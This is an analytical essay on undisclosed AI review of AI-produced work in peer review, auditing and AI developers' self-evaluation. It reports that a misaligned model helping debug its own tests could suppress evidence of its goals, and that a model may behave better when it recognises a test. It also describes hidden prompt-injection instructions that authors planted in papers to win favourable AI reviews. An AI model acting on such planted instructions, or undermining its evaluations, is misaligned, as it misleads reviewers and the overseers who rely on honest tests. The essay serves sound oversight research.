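A reviewer who pastes a paper into a model may be asking it to review text that another model wrote. In Emi's count for ICLR 2026, about 9 percent of papers had more than 50 percent AI content. If fully AI-generated reviews were distributed randomly across papers, about 2 percent of all reviews, or some 1,400, would have been AI-generated reviews of mostly AI-written papers. That share is probably growing. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 28.2 percent of submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, contained AI-generated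 text in every passage the classifier checked.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation. They had DeepSeek models write a counterpart to each of 100 human-written ICLR papers from the same keywords. A review system then imitated the whole conference process, with three reviewers, an author reply, second reviews and a metareview, using a single model for every role. The current version of the study repeats the reviews with three models released in 2026. Papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10 counted as accepted.

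| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI-written papers | Human papers accepted | AI-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models scored the AI-written papers higher. The DeepSeek reviewer gave papers by older DeepSeek models an advantage of 0.17 points, compared with 0.14 from Gemini and 0.33 from GPT-5.5, so the reviewer from the same developer did not show the largest advantage. This looks more like a shared bias toward AI writing than a bias toward a particular developer's models.

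Li and colleagues had matched the AI-written and human papers by topic but not by quality, so the AI-written papers may have been better. To test this, the team selected the 15 pairs in which the reviewing models most favoured the AI-written paper. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them, and two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent, and called the rest ties.

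That split of 17 judgements to 10 could easily arise by chance. Choosing the pairs with the widest gaps also exaggerates the disagreement, because those are the pairs where the models were most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper. A random sample of pairs would better show how often model and human judgements differ.

The AI-written papers also reported results of experiments that nobody had run. Because the experiments would have been expensive, the system predicted their results and capped any improvement at the level in the matching human paper. The reviewing models would still have accepted between 56 and 71 percent of these papers. Human readers given only the text might also have missed that the results were invented, and they chose the invented research in a third of their judgements. But a reviewer who knows the field may find a result implausible or ask to see the code.

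Several differences in design could explain why Li and colleagues found a preference for AI writing while Sharma and colleagues found little evidence of one:

| | Sharma and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Real papers, some with AI-assisted text | Real papers, and papers that models wrote in full |
| Reviews | Mostly real reviews, some AI-assisted; others fully generated by GPT-4o | Fully generated by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro |
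| Control for quality | Human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper | Same keywords, with a human check of 15 pairs |

The results are compatible. A person who edits a model's review may remove a preference the model would show by itself, and a paper with some AI-assisted text resembles AI writing much less than one a model wrote in full. Neither design fully isolates the preference. Doing so would require many human experts to rate a random sample of both kinds of paper, so that researchers could compare AI reviews of equally good work.

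Li and colleagues also found a bias that doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. Models scored papers about risks, unfairness or the failures of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after five rounds of revision were about these problems, although ICLR had accepted several of them. If many reviewers delegate to AI, research on these problems could lose points from each of them.

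### The case that AI reviews are better

Human peer review is a low standard to beat. NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10 percent of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Kim, Deng and colleagues also cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the researchers had inserted. If a model does better, a reviewer who uses one may be helping the author.

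The strongest evidence for this is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays experts well to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Former editors of major journals said these reviews were among the best they had seen.

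Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers at its maximum reasoning setting. One version received the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. Another had a prompt written for AI reviewing and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews blind, and former editors judged a sample. The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

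An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington repeated the test with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and checked each review's claims against the manuscript. They chose GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews because a judge from the same developer might favour a model from its own family. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers share many errors, so GPT-5.5 could reward a mistaken criticism from Claude because it makes the same mistake. The former editors' verdicts are therefore more convincing evidence.

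Other recent comparisons have mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. These studies used different models and journals, so the best current systems may still outperform most human reviewers.

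In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from human reviewers and three AI systems. They judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

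On a measure combining all three judgements, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the best human. All three AI systems beat the lowest-rated human on correctness, importance and evidence. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

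The AI systems had one advantage in the comparison because the researchers told them to make at most five criticisms per paper. They made 4.2 on average, while human reviews contained 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the most important points will usually score higher on average than one who also lists typing errors. Asking the human reviewers for their five best points would have been a fairer test.

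The AI systems also had weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across a long paper and its supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious. An editor outside the subfield might not notice that such a criticism is wrong.

Both studies measured how well models criticise a paper, which is different from deciding whether to accept it. King and Worthington's human reviewers were told not to focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal. A model can make five useful criticisms of a weak paper and still give it a 6, as GPT-4o often did. Newer models are better at judging whether to accept a paper. In Li and colleagues' test on 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, GPT-5.5 predicted the decision correctly 80 percent of the time. But the test excluded papers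 with human scores between 4 and 6, which are the hardest to decide.

### Overlap, and the difference between secret and open use

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also measured how much the reviewers repeated one another. The overlap was 21.0 percent between pairs of AI systems and 3.1 percent between pairs of human reviewers, even though the AI systems came from three developers. Two reviewers who use the same model would probably overlap even more. King and Worthington generated only one AI review per paper in each version, so they could not measure overlap. They note that they did not study the collective effects of a switch to AI reviewing.

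The first AI review of a paper is about as useful for coverage as another person's, and it also finds problems that people miss. An AI system raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human did (25.8 percent). About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms had no similar counterpart in the human reviews. A second AI review adds less, because much of it repeats the first.

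This is why it matters whether the editor knows about the AI use. An editor who orders an AI review can label it and ask the human reviewers to concentrate on other things. The AAAI conference did the first of these in 2026, when it added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. If three reviewers secretly consult the same model and raise the same objection, the editor may take their agreement as strong evidence that the objection is right.

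The good results also depend on the set-up. King and Worthington used a leading model at its highest setting with detailed instructions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave their AI systems the figures, supplementary files and code as well as the text. A busy reviewer may paste the paper into a cheaper model with a one-line request, and the editor cannot tell which kind of set-up produced the report.

In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler writes as an editor who regrets accepting a generic report. Nesseler argues that authors should not have to wait half a year for reviews their own AI could have written in under a minute. Authors can already buy such feedback for very little, and they submit to a journal partly to learn what someone else in their field thinks.

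Secret use of AI is most defensible when the alternative is a careless human review. All three AI systems outperformed the lowest-rated human reviewer, so an author who would have received that reviewer's report might be better off with an AI's. The author would benefit even more if the reviewer disclosed the AI use, because the editor could then look for another human reviewer.

Emi cites two arguments by the economist Alex Imas against tolerating generated reviews alongside human ones. The first is that generated reviews take so little effort to produce that they will crowd out human judgement within a few review cycles if editors can't tell the two apart. The second is that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. Imas argues that a conference should automate the whole process if models are better reviewers, but has to penalise generated reviews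 if it wants human judgement. The results from the 45 scientists suggest a third option, which is to combine one labelled AI review with several human ones, since together they would raise a wider range of points than either kind alone.

### How authors can influence an AI reviewer

An author who suspects that a model will review a paper can write for that model. Li and colleagues had an LLM reword human papers without changing the content or results. Papers that originally averaged 5.69 averaged 5.94 after the LLM had rewritten 40 percent of the text. Authors have honest reasons to polish their writing, but this close to the threshold of 6, a gain of that size could turn a rejection into an acceptance with no improvement in the research.

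Authors can also revise a paper until the model's reviews no longer contain complaints. When Li and colleagues had an LLM revise papers in response to AI reviews, the scores rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Two people then checked complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not the second. Of the 174 that rewriting could have fixed, the revision had addressed only 81. The other 93 had disappeared from the reviews although the problem was still in the paper. Some may have disappeared because a model's reviews vary from one run to the next, which still benefits the author.

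Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers directly by hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 papers posted online before peer review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The instructions, which a human reader would not normally see, were to give a positive assessment. As Sharma and colleagues note, two research teams have shown that such instructions can manipulate AI reviews.

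A co-author at KAIST called the practice inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from ICML 2025. A professor at Waseda defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. ICML had banned LLMs from reviewing that year, so the instruction could affect only reviewers who broke the rules. But an author who wanted to expose them could have used an instruction that revealed the LLM's involvement without asking for praise, as ICML's organisers did in 2026.

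The organisers of ICML 2025 said that hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper was misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use a model. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers are not supposed to accept one.

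## Undisclosed AI use in auditing and professional review

A company's annual accounts go through more checks than a scientific paper, but outsiders see almost none of them. The company's staff keep the records and prepare the accounts. An outside audit firm then tests the figures, with junior staff doing much of the work. An engagement partner directs them and signs the audit opinion. For listed companies, an experienced auditor from outside the team, called the engagement quality reviewer, must also assess the team's most important judgements before the partner signs. A regulator may later inspect the audit file, which holds the evidence and the team's reasoning.

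People at nearly every layer of financial reporting and auditing already use AI or are considering it. *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes its staff's conversations with companies and audit firms. Some companies used generative AI to draft internal documents and help reconcile accounts. Some audit firms let staff use it to write first drafts of memos, and firms thought it might later check whether audit documentation was complete, which is part of a reviewer's job.

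The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in Britain. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses of AI in audit firms, such as matching documents to samples, summarising minutes and automating some audit procedures. Inspectors may also adopt AI. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US industry group, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) named 12 people in July to a council that will advise on inspections, including the use of AI.

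The client, the audit team and the regulator could all use the same model on one audit without intending to, because they don't routinely tell one another which model they used for what. None of the evidence above shows that this has happened.

### One wrong revenue estimate

Suppose an engineering company is building an automated warehouse for 10 million euros, plus a bonus of 2 million if the warehouse opens by June. At the end of December the work is 60 percent complete. The finance team asks a model to draft the revenue estimate. The model includes the bonus, because the company earned one on each of its last five projects, and arrives at 7.2 million euros (60 percent of 12 million).

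But the site manager noted in the November log that a supplier had postponed the cranes until August. Under accounting rules, a company can count a bonus as revenue only if it is highly probable that the company won't have to reverse a significant part of that revenue later. Without the bonus, the estimate should be 6 million euros (60 percent of 10 million), so the draft overstates revenue by 1.2 million.

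The draft is easy to believe because its arithmetic is correct, the contract does offer a bonus, and the company's record supports the assumption. Suppose everyone who checks the estimate gives the previous person's document to the same model.

| Who checks | What that person should do | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's financial controller | Ask the site manager whether the project is on schedule | The estimate is consistent with the contract |
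| Junior auditor | Compare the estimate with evidence from outside the finance team, such as the site log | The calculation is correct and the contract includes a bonus |
| Engagement partner | Challenge the assumption that the warehouse will open by June | The junior's notes support the conclusion |
| Quality reviewer | Ask why the team accepted the bonus | The team tested revenue and found no exceptions |
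| Regulator's inspector | Go back to the original evidence | The file contains the required documents |

Each answer is reasonable for the documents the model received. Nobody gave it the site log, so a better model, or one from another developer, could easily give the same answers. A similar problem appeared in Gun's loan-terms experiment, in which four models missed the same limits because they had all read the same selected passages. Even if the junior auditor did upload the log, the model might repeat its original mistake and put too much weight on the five earlier bonuses.

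The later reviewers also have less to work with. The contract and site records might run to hundreds of pages, the finance team's memo to five, the junior's notes to two, and the quality reviewer's summary to a paragraph. By then the June deadline may have disappeared. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) calls this information distortion risk, meaning that information can change as it passes through the parts of an AI system even when every part works as it should. It also warns that later steps can magnify small errors. The guidance describes components inside one system, but five people who each ask a model about the last person's document create a similar chain.

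If only the quality reviewer delegates to AI, the junior auditor or the partner may still find the log. The danger is greatest when the junior delegates, because the partner and the quality reviewer mostly rely on the evidence the junior collected.

AI could also make this error easier to catch. The FRC gives the hypothetical example of a tool that reads all of a client's contracts and looks for signs of risk, such as the words "bonus" or "refund". It scores each contract, and auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. An ordinary sample might have missed the warehouse contract, but this tool would at least record the bonus clause. An auditor would then have a reason to ask about the June deadline.

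The firm in that example does not require anyone to check the tool's classification of each contract. Auditors consider whether the overall result fits their understanding of the client, handle the cases the tool refers to them, and watch for signs that it has missed something. But the firm chose this arrangement openly and tested the tool on contracts with known risks. It can lower the threshold if the tool misses too many risky contracts, but it can't make that adjustment when a partner privately asks a chatbot whether the revenue section looks sound.

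### What the ethics rules cover

The international ethics code makes the accountant responsible but contains less guidance on shared models. The self-review threat does not formally arise in the warehouse example, because none of the five people who check the estimate prepared it.

FM magazine's *IESBA issues code revisions to incorporate growing digitisation* describes changes to the code that took effect in December 2024, including independence rules on when a firm may provide technology-related services to a company it audits. These rules would matter if the audit firm had sold the engineering company the tool that produced the revenue estimate. If the company and the auditor separately subscribe to the same commercial model, neither has provided a service to the other, so the rules do not obviously apply, even though the audit could lose much of the protection that independence is meant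 to provide.

In July 2026, IESBA announced staff guidance on emerging technologies (IESBA, 2026). Under the guidance, accountants should apply an inquiring mind, professional judgement and appropriate human oversight to what technology produces, and they are responsible for their decisions however much of the work is automated. The guidance also identifies characteristics that can create or increase ethical threats, and those named in the announcement, such as opacity, autonomy and speed, are properties of the technology itself. Several parties to an audit may also depend on the same model, a separate issue that IESBA could address in the AI guidance it plans to publish next.

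British and Irish accountancy bodies take the same position on responsibility. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) tells accountants they "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what their AI tools produce. It adds that the risks are more likely to materialise when people use AI at scale, at speed or with little human oversight.

The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, has so far preferred guidance to new rules. In December 2025 it agreed to develop non-binding material on applying its quality management standards to AI and other new technologies, partly because it can produce guidance faster than standards (IAASB, 2026). A quality reviewer who secretly delegates the review to AI therefore remains responsible for it, but the warehouse error might stay hidden until the company misses its bonus.

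### What regulators found inside audit firms

*Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), published by the regulator, the FRC, examined how Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approved and monitored the software their teams used to assess risks or gather evidence. All six had processes for testing tools before release, though some of these processes were less mature and lacked documented policies.

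After release, the firms mainly counted how many teams used the most popular tools, typically to manage licences. The FRC found "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. One firm compared usage with targets, but usage does not show whether auditors found more errors or became careless.

The firms also did not generally monitor whether teams used only authorised and current tools. They relied on preventive controls, such as blocking unauthorised downloads and removing old software from staff devices. These controls might not stop a reviewer from opening a chatbot in a browser.

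The findings are also somewhat dated. The FRC requested the information in April 2024 and discussed it with the firms that summer, when their generative AI was limited to tools such as productivity chatbots. The firms may have improved their monitoring since. The FRC's 2026 guidance recommends tracking how tools affect audit quality, but does not report whether the firms now do so.

An auditor's private request to an AI model may not appear in the audit file. In June 2025, guidance from the UK's Financial Reporting Council told firms that the file must document automated tools that use AI. Its definition of these tools covers technology that auditors use to assess risks or obtain evidence. A partner who asks a model whether the finished file looks sound is arguably doing neither, so the file could satisfy the guidance without mentioning the model.

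The 2026 guidance warns repeatedly about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. It suggests a reviewer might form an independent view before comparing it with the tool's output. For example, the reviewer could write their own list of risks before reading the AI's. In the warehouse example, the partner would ask which facts could make the estimate wrong before reading the junior's conclusion. But the FRC wrote the guidance mainly for the central teams that develop audit tools, and the guidance deals with tools the firm knows about.

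The FRC also sees value in having models check one another. It notes that different models may have different abilities and biases, and argues that even the same model can provide a meaningful review if its instructions give it different priorities. The code-review experiment described earlier partly supports the claim about same-model review, which helped only one of the two models. In the warehouse case, it could help to tell the model to look for reasons the company might lose the bonus, provided that somebody also supplied the site log.

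Undisclosed delegation can invalidate an assumption that a firm made when it approved a tool. In another of the FRC's examples, a firm accepts some errors from a tool that summarises board minutes because its auditors must also read the minutes themselves. Without that requirement, the firm would have demanded greater accuracy.

Suppose the tool omits an important matter from 40 of every 1,000 summaries. Auditors who read the minutes find 30 of these omissions, leaving 10, which the firm considers acceptable. If busy auditors instead ask a model to compare the minutes with the summary, and the model finds only 10 of the omissions, 30 will remain. The firm will still believe that only 10 remain, because nothing in its tests of the summary tool has changed.

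Not every procedure necessarily needs more human reading. The FRC allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. For example, a tool that examines every contract imperfectly may improve the audit more than a person who examines a few contracts well. But the firm can't judge this without knowing which work people still do.

The American evidence is older and less detailed. The PCAOB staff spoke mostly to larger firms, which together audited most of the US stock market by value. In 2024 those firms mainly used generative AI for administration and research, and some banned it from audit procedures. Some said their supervision policies had not changed and that they expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as carefully as any other work. The staff did not test whether supervisors met these expectations or measure the effect of AI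 on audit quality.

Some of the firms told PCAOB staff that their clients' use of generative AI could increase existing risks, including those related to the separation of duties. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), PCAOB board member Christina Ho says that the agency has fallen behind on AI and that audit firms need clear guidance on using it responsibly.

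### What the known failures show

A professional document can end up with invented references in different ways, though news reports often treat every case as a failure to check AI. A model may have written the faulty text, a person may have read it carelessly, or a reviewer may have asked a model for the verdict. Only the last is delegated review, and proving it takes something like an admission or a record of the reviewer's prompts.

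The best-documented consulting case is a Deloitte report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. A document released by the Department of Finance describes the job as an independent assurance review, which included comparing the system's code with legislation and policy. As in an audit of accounts, the client was paying for an outside judgement.

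The report appeared on the department's website in July 2025. It cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, raised the alarm.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI. According to Accounting Times' *Deloitte to refund government after using AI in $440k report* (2025), the department had licensed the tool, which used GPT-4o, and hosted it on its own systems. The department therefore had access to the same model as Deloitte, but there is no published evidence that either used it to review the report. Deloitte had not confirmed that AI caused the errors, although these models are known to invent references.

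On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract. The department corrected the report again on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The case shows that AI was used to prepare the report and, by Deloitte's own account, that review failed, but it does not show that a reviewer delegated the work to AI. The reviewer may have skipped the references, read only the findings, or never received the report. The department's staff also did not catch the faulty references before publication. In emails released by DEWR (2025), an official proposed that the department send its final edits by the end of 2 July and that Deloitte deal with them the next day. Deloitte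 dated the report 4 July. This schedule left little time for a last check, but people may have read earlier drafts, so haste may not have caused the failure.

Deloitte and the department disagreed somewhat about how much the errors mattered. Fortune (2025) quotes Deloitte as saying that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. A department spokesperson also said that the substance remained, but in its letter to the firm, DEWR (2025) had warned that the false citations risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. Findings can be right even when their references are invented, but readers can't use those references to check them.

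Fortune also reported in November 2025 that a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, contained research that AI had apparently fabricated. This again suggests that the report's producer used AI and did not check the sources adequately, not that a reviewer consulted a model.

In 2026, news outlets reported that KPMG Australia had penalised staff for using AI in internal tests. A test is meant to establish what an employee knows, so using AI to answer it hides the absence of personal judgement, much as undisclosed delegation does. The case suggests that professionals will give AI a task their firm wants them to do personally. It does not show that they do the same when they review audits, because these employees were not reviewing anyone's work.

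The court cases are more relevant, because the judges required lawyers to explain how they had worked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer reviewed the brief carelessly and signed it without reading the cited cases. His colleague did rely on the model that had produced the error to check it, but he was checking his own research rather than reviewing someone else's.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the lawyer who relied on other AI platforms also wrote the briefs, so no second person's judgement was missing from the record. The opposing lawyers could have acted as second readers, but they did not alert the court to the false quotations. Nothing suggests that they had asked a model about the quotations, and they may not have looked up the cases.

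So none of these cases matches the warehouse example, where an auditor signs a model's verdict on somebody else's work. Researchers have no evidence here comparable to ICLR's classifier counts or ICML's survey and randomised experiment. The regulators' publications do not estimate how many audit reviewers delegate to AI or how many errors they miss as a result.

Undisclosed AI use in auditing is hard to study mainly because audit files are confidential. They contain a client's contracts, forecasts and other private information, and the public normally sees only the auditor's final report. Outside researchers can't run a classifier on reviewers' notes to detect AI text, or compare two reviewers' opinions of the same estimate. Regulators can inspect the files, but a file may show only that the partner approved the revenue section. Confidentiality also gives reviewers another reason to keep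 quiet about using AI, since pasting client data into an unapproved chatbot could break the firm's rules.

Failures that become public are also a poor sample of all failures. An invented court case or academic paper is easy to expose because anyone can search for it and find nothing. Rudge could challenge the Deloitte report because the department had put it online. But the inflated warehouse revenue would be part of a much larger total in the published accounts, and outsiders would not have the contract or site log to check it against.

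## AI developers who check a model with the same model

An AI company has to assess each new model before release, and the new model is often the most capable tool its staff have for the job. The producer and the reviewer can then be the same model. Outsiders know more about this practice than about audit files, because developers publish system cards, which are long documents that describe how they tested a model.

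### The Opus 4.6 disclosure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests designed to measure it.

An honest mistake could do similar damage. Suppose a test measures whether a model can help with a dangerous laboratory task, and a bug in the grading software marks some correct answers as wrong. The low score makes the model look safer than it is. If staff ask the same model to check the grading and it misses the bug, they have no reason to look again, because the score is reassuring. If the model also wrote the grading code earlier in the conversation, self-attribution bias could make it even more lenient.

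Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small for Opus 4.6. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that could have found that evidence ran on software the model had helped to debug.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred models trained this way has dangerous goals, and a sound assessment exposes 80 percent of such models with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model has dangerous goals falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But if such a model could use its access to cut the detection rate to 20 percent, the chance after a clean result would still be about 0.8 percent, so the company would learn little from the assessment.

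The assessment was only partly circular, because Anthropic also drew on staff experience with the model, methods that examine its internal activity, and outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the company's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

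Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, its own teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe them in that warning.

Because Anthropic disclosed the practice, readers can give the results less weight, and the company can decide which tests to repeat without the model's help. Undisclosed use by individual employees would be harder to correct for. In Anthropic's process, specialist teams write a report on a model's capabilities, and a separate team criticises it before the chief executive and another senior official decide which safeguards apply. If a member of the second team pasted the report into Opus 4.6 and passed on its comments, the record would still show that a separate team had reviewed the report.

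This decision also depended heavily on personal judgement. Opus 4.6's scores were roughly high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model could automate a junior researcher's job. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do so. If a respondent had asked Claude to help answer, the response would have been the model's description of itself rather than an independent opinion. There is no evidence that any reviewer or respondent did this.

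Other developers have disclosed less. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, says that earlier OpenAI models supervised the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for an OpenAI release. An older model from the same developer is a more independent supervisor than the new model would be, but the two probably share many errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival had published anything about its own safeguards comparable to Anthropic's August risk report. Those rivals would include Google DeepMind.

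### Who reads the code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague read every line at the old speed, an hour of daily review would become eight. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

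Claude already does part of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced in March that a team of Claude agents was reviewing nearly every pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent before the agents were introduced to 54 percent afterwards. The agents reported problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication in a live service, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it themselves.

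Most of these figures describe the comments the agents made, so they are little help in estimating how many faults the agents missed. One exception is a retrospective test in which Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That would be a gain, since those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. Most new code now comes from Claude, and as Han argues, a reviewer's miss rate on somebody else's errors may not apply to the producer's own errors. A test on bugs that Claude had written would be more useful.

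None of these figures shows how many changes a person reads. In March, a person at Anthropic still decided whether to approve a pull request, although the company said customers had told it that many pull requests get only a skim. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) infers from the August report, which describes code reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. Both accounts can be true if a person approves every change but reads few of them. The approval log would then resemble the credit manager's, recording a person's approval even for changes that no person had read.

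Public projects offer a rough comparison. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, examined 268 agent-written pull requests that established projects had merged by August 2026, and found that 54.5 percent had no human reviewer. Whoever instructed the agent may have read the code without being listed as a reviewer, and AI developers may have stricter rules for their own systems.

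Engineers may also check a lot of Claude's work before they submit it. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Engineers tended to give it low-stakes tasks and tasks with results that were easy to check. An engineer's own check is useful, but it can't replace the approver's in a two-party check, because an engineer who directed Claude is one of the work's producers.

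Some of the evidence that Claude writes good code also comes from Claude's own grading. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. The judge had some outside evidence, because a session counted as a success only if the user hadn't needed to correct the work. But a user who missed a fault wouldn't have corrected it, and the judge might have missed it too.

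### The contractor-chat review

The August risk report also contains a review in which a model chose what people would read. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports, a faulty setting disabled the filters on these conversations that were meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting also disabled the logging of suspicious messages, so there was no list of cases to look up.

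Anthropic therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent in that period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and 62 from everything else. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

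| Group | Size | Reported reading by staff | What the reading can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, other sources | 62 transcripts | All 62 | How many contained misuse, if staff judged them correctly |
| Flagged, red-teaming | 378 transcripts | 30 at random | An upper limit on how many contained misuse |
| Flagged, Anthropic's own teams | 757 transcripts | None | Nothing |
| Not flagged | Nearly all of the 133 million exchanges | None | Nothing |

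For the red-teaming group, the sample sets only a loose limit on how many transcripts could contain misuse. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains no misuse, then with 95 percent confidence, at most about 34 of the 378 contain any. This matters because Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 a person planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

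The design can show how many of Sonnet 5's alarms were false, but not how many dangerous conversations it missed. To estimate the number missed, staff would have to read some of the transcripts it did not flag, and The Next Web mentions no such sample. If Sonnet 5 had failed to flag 20 conversations with a would-be attacker, staff would have read the same 92 transcripts and reached the same conclusion.

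A simple random sample of the rest would be of limited help because misuse is rare. If there were 10 million transcripts and staff read 3,000 of the unflagged ones without finding any misuse, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained misuse. That would still allow for almost 10,000 cases. Staff could search more efficiently by concentrating on transcripts that Sonnet 5 had nearly flagged, or that mention particular organisms or equipment.

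The red-teaming transcripts could provide another test. Anthropic knows that many of them contain deliberate attempts to get dangerous help, so the share of those attempts that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough estimate of its miss rate. The figure of 378 isn't enough without the number Sonnet 5 should have flagged. Real attackers would probably also be less obvious than people whose job is to attack the model.

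This was a milder case of self-review than the debugging of Opus 4.6. Sonnet 5 was judging messages from people, so a preference for its own writing could hardly have affected the result, but Sonnet 5 did control what the human reviewers saw. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it thought the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems.

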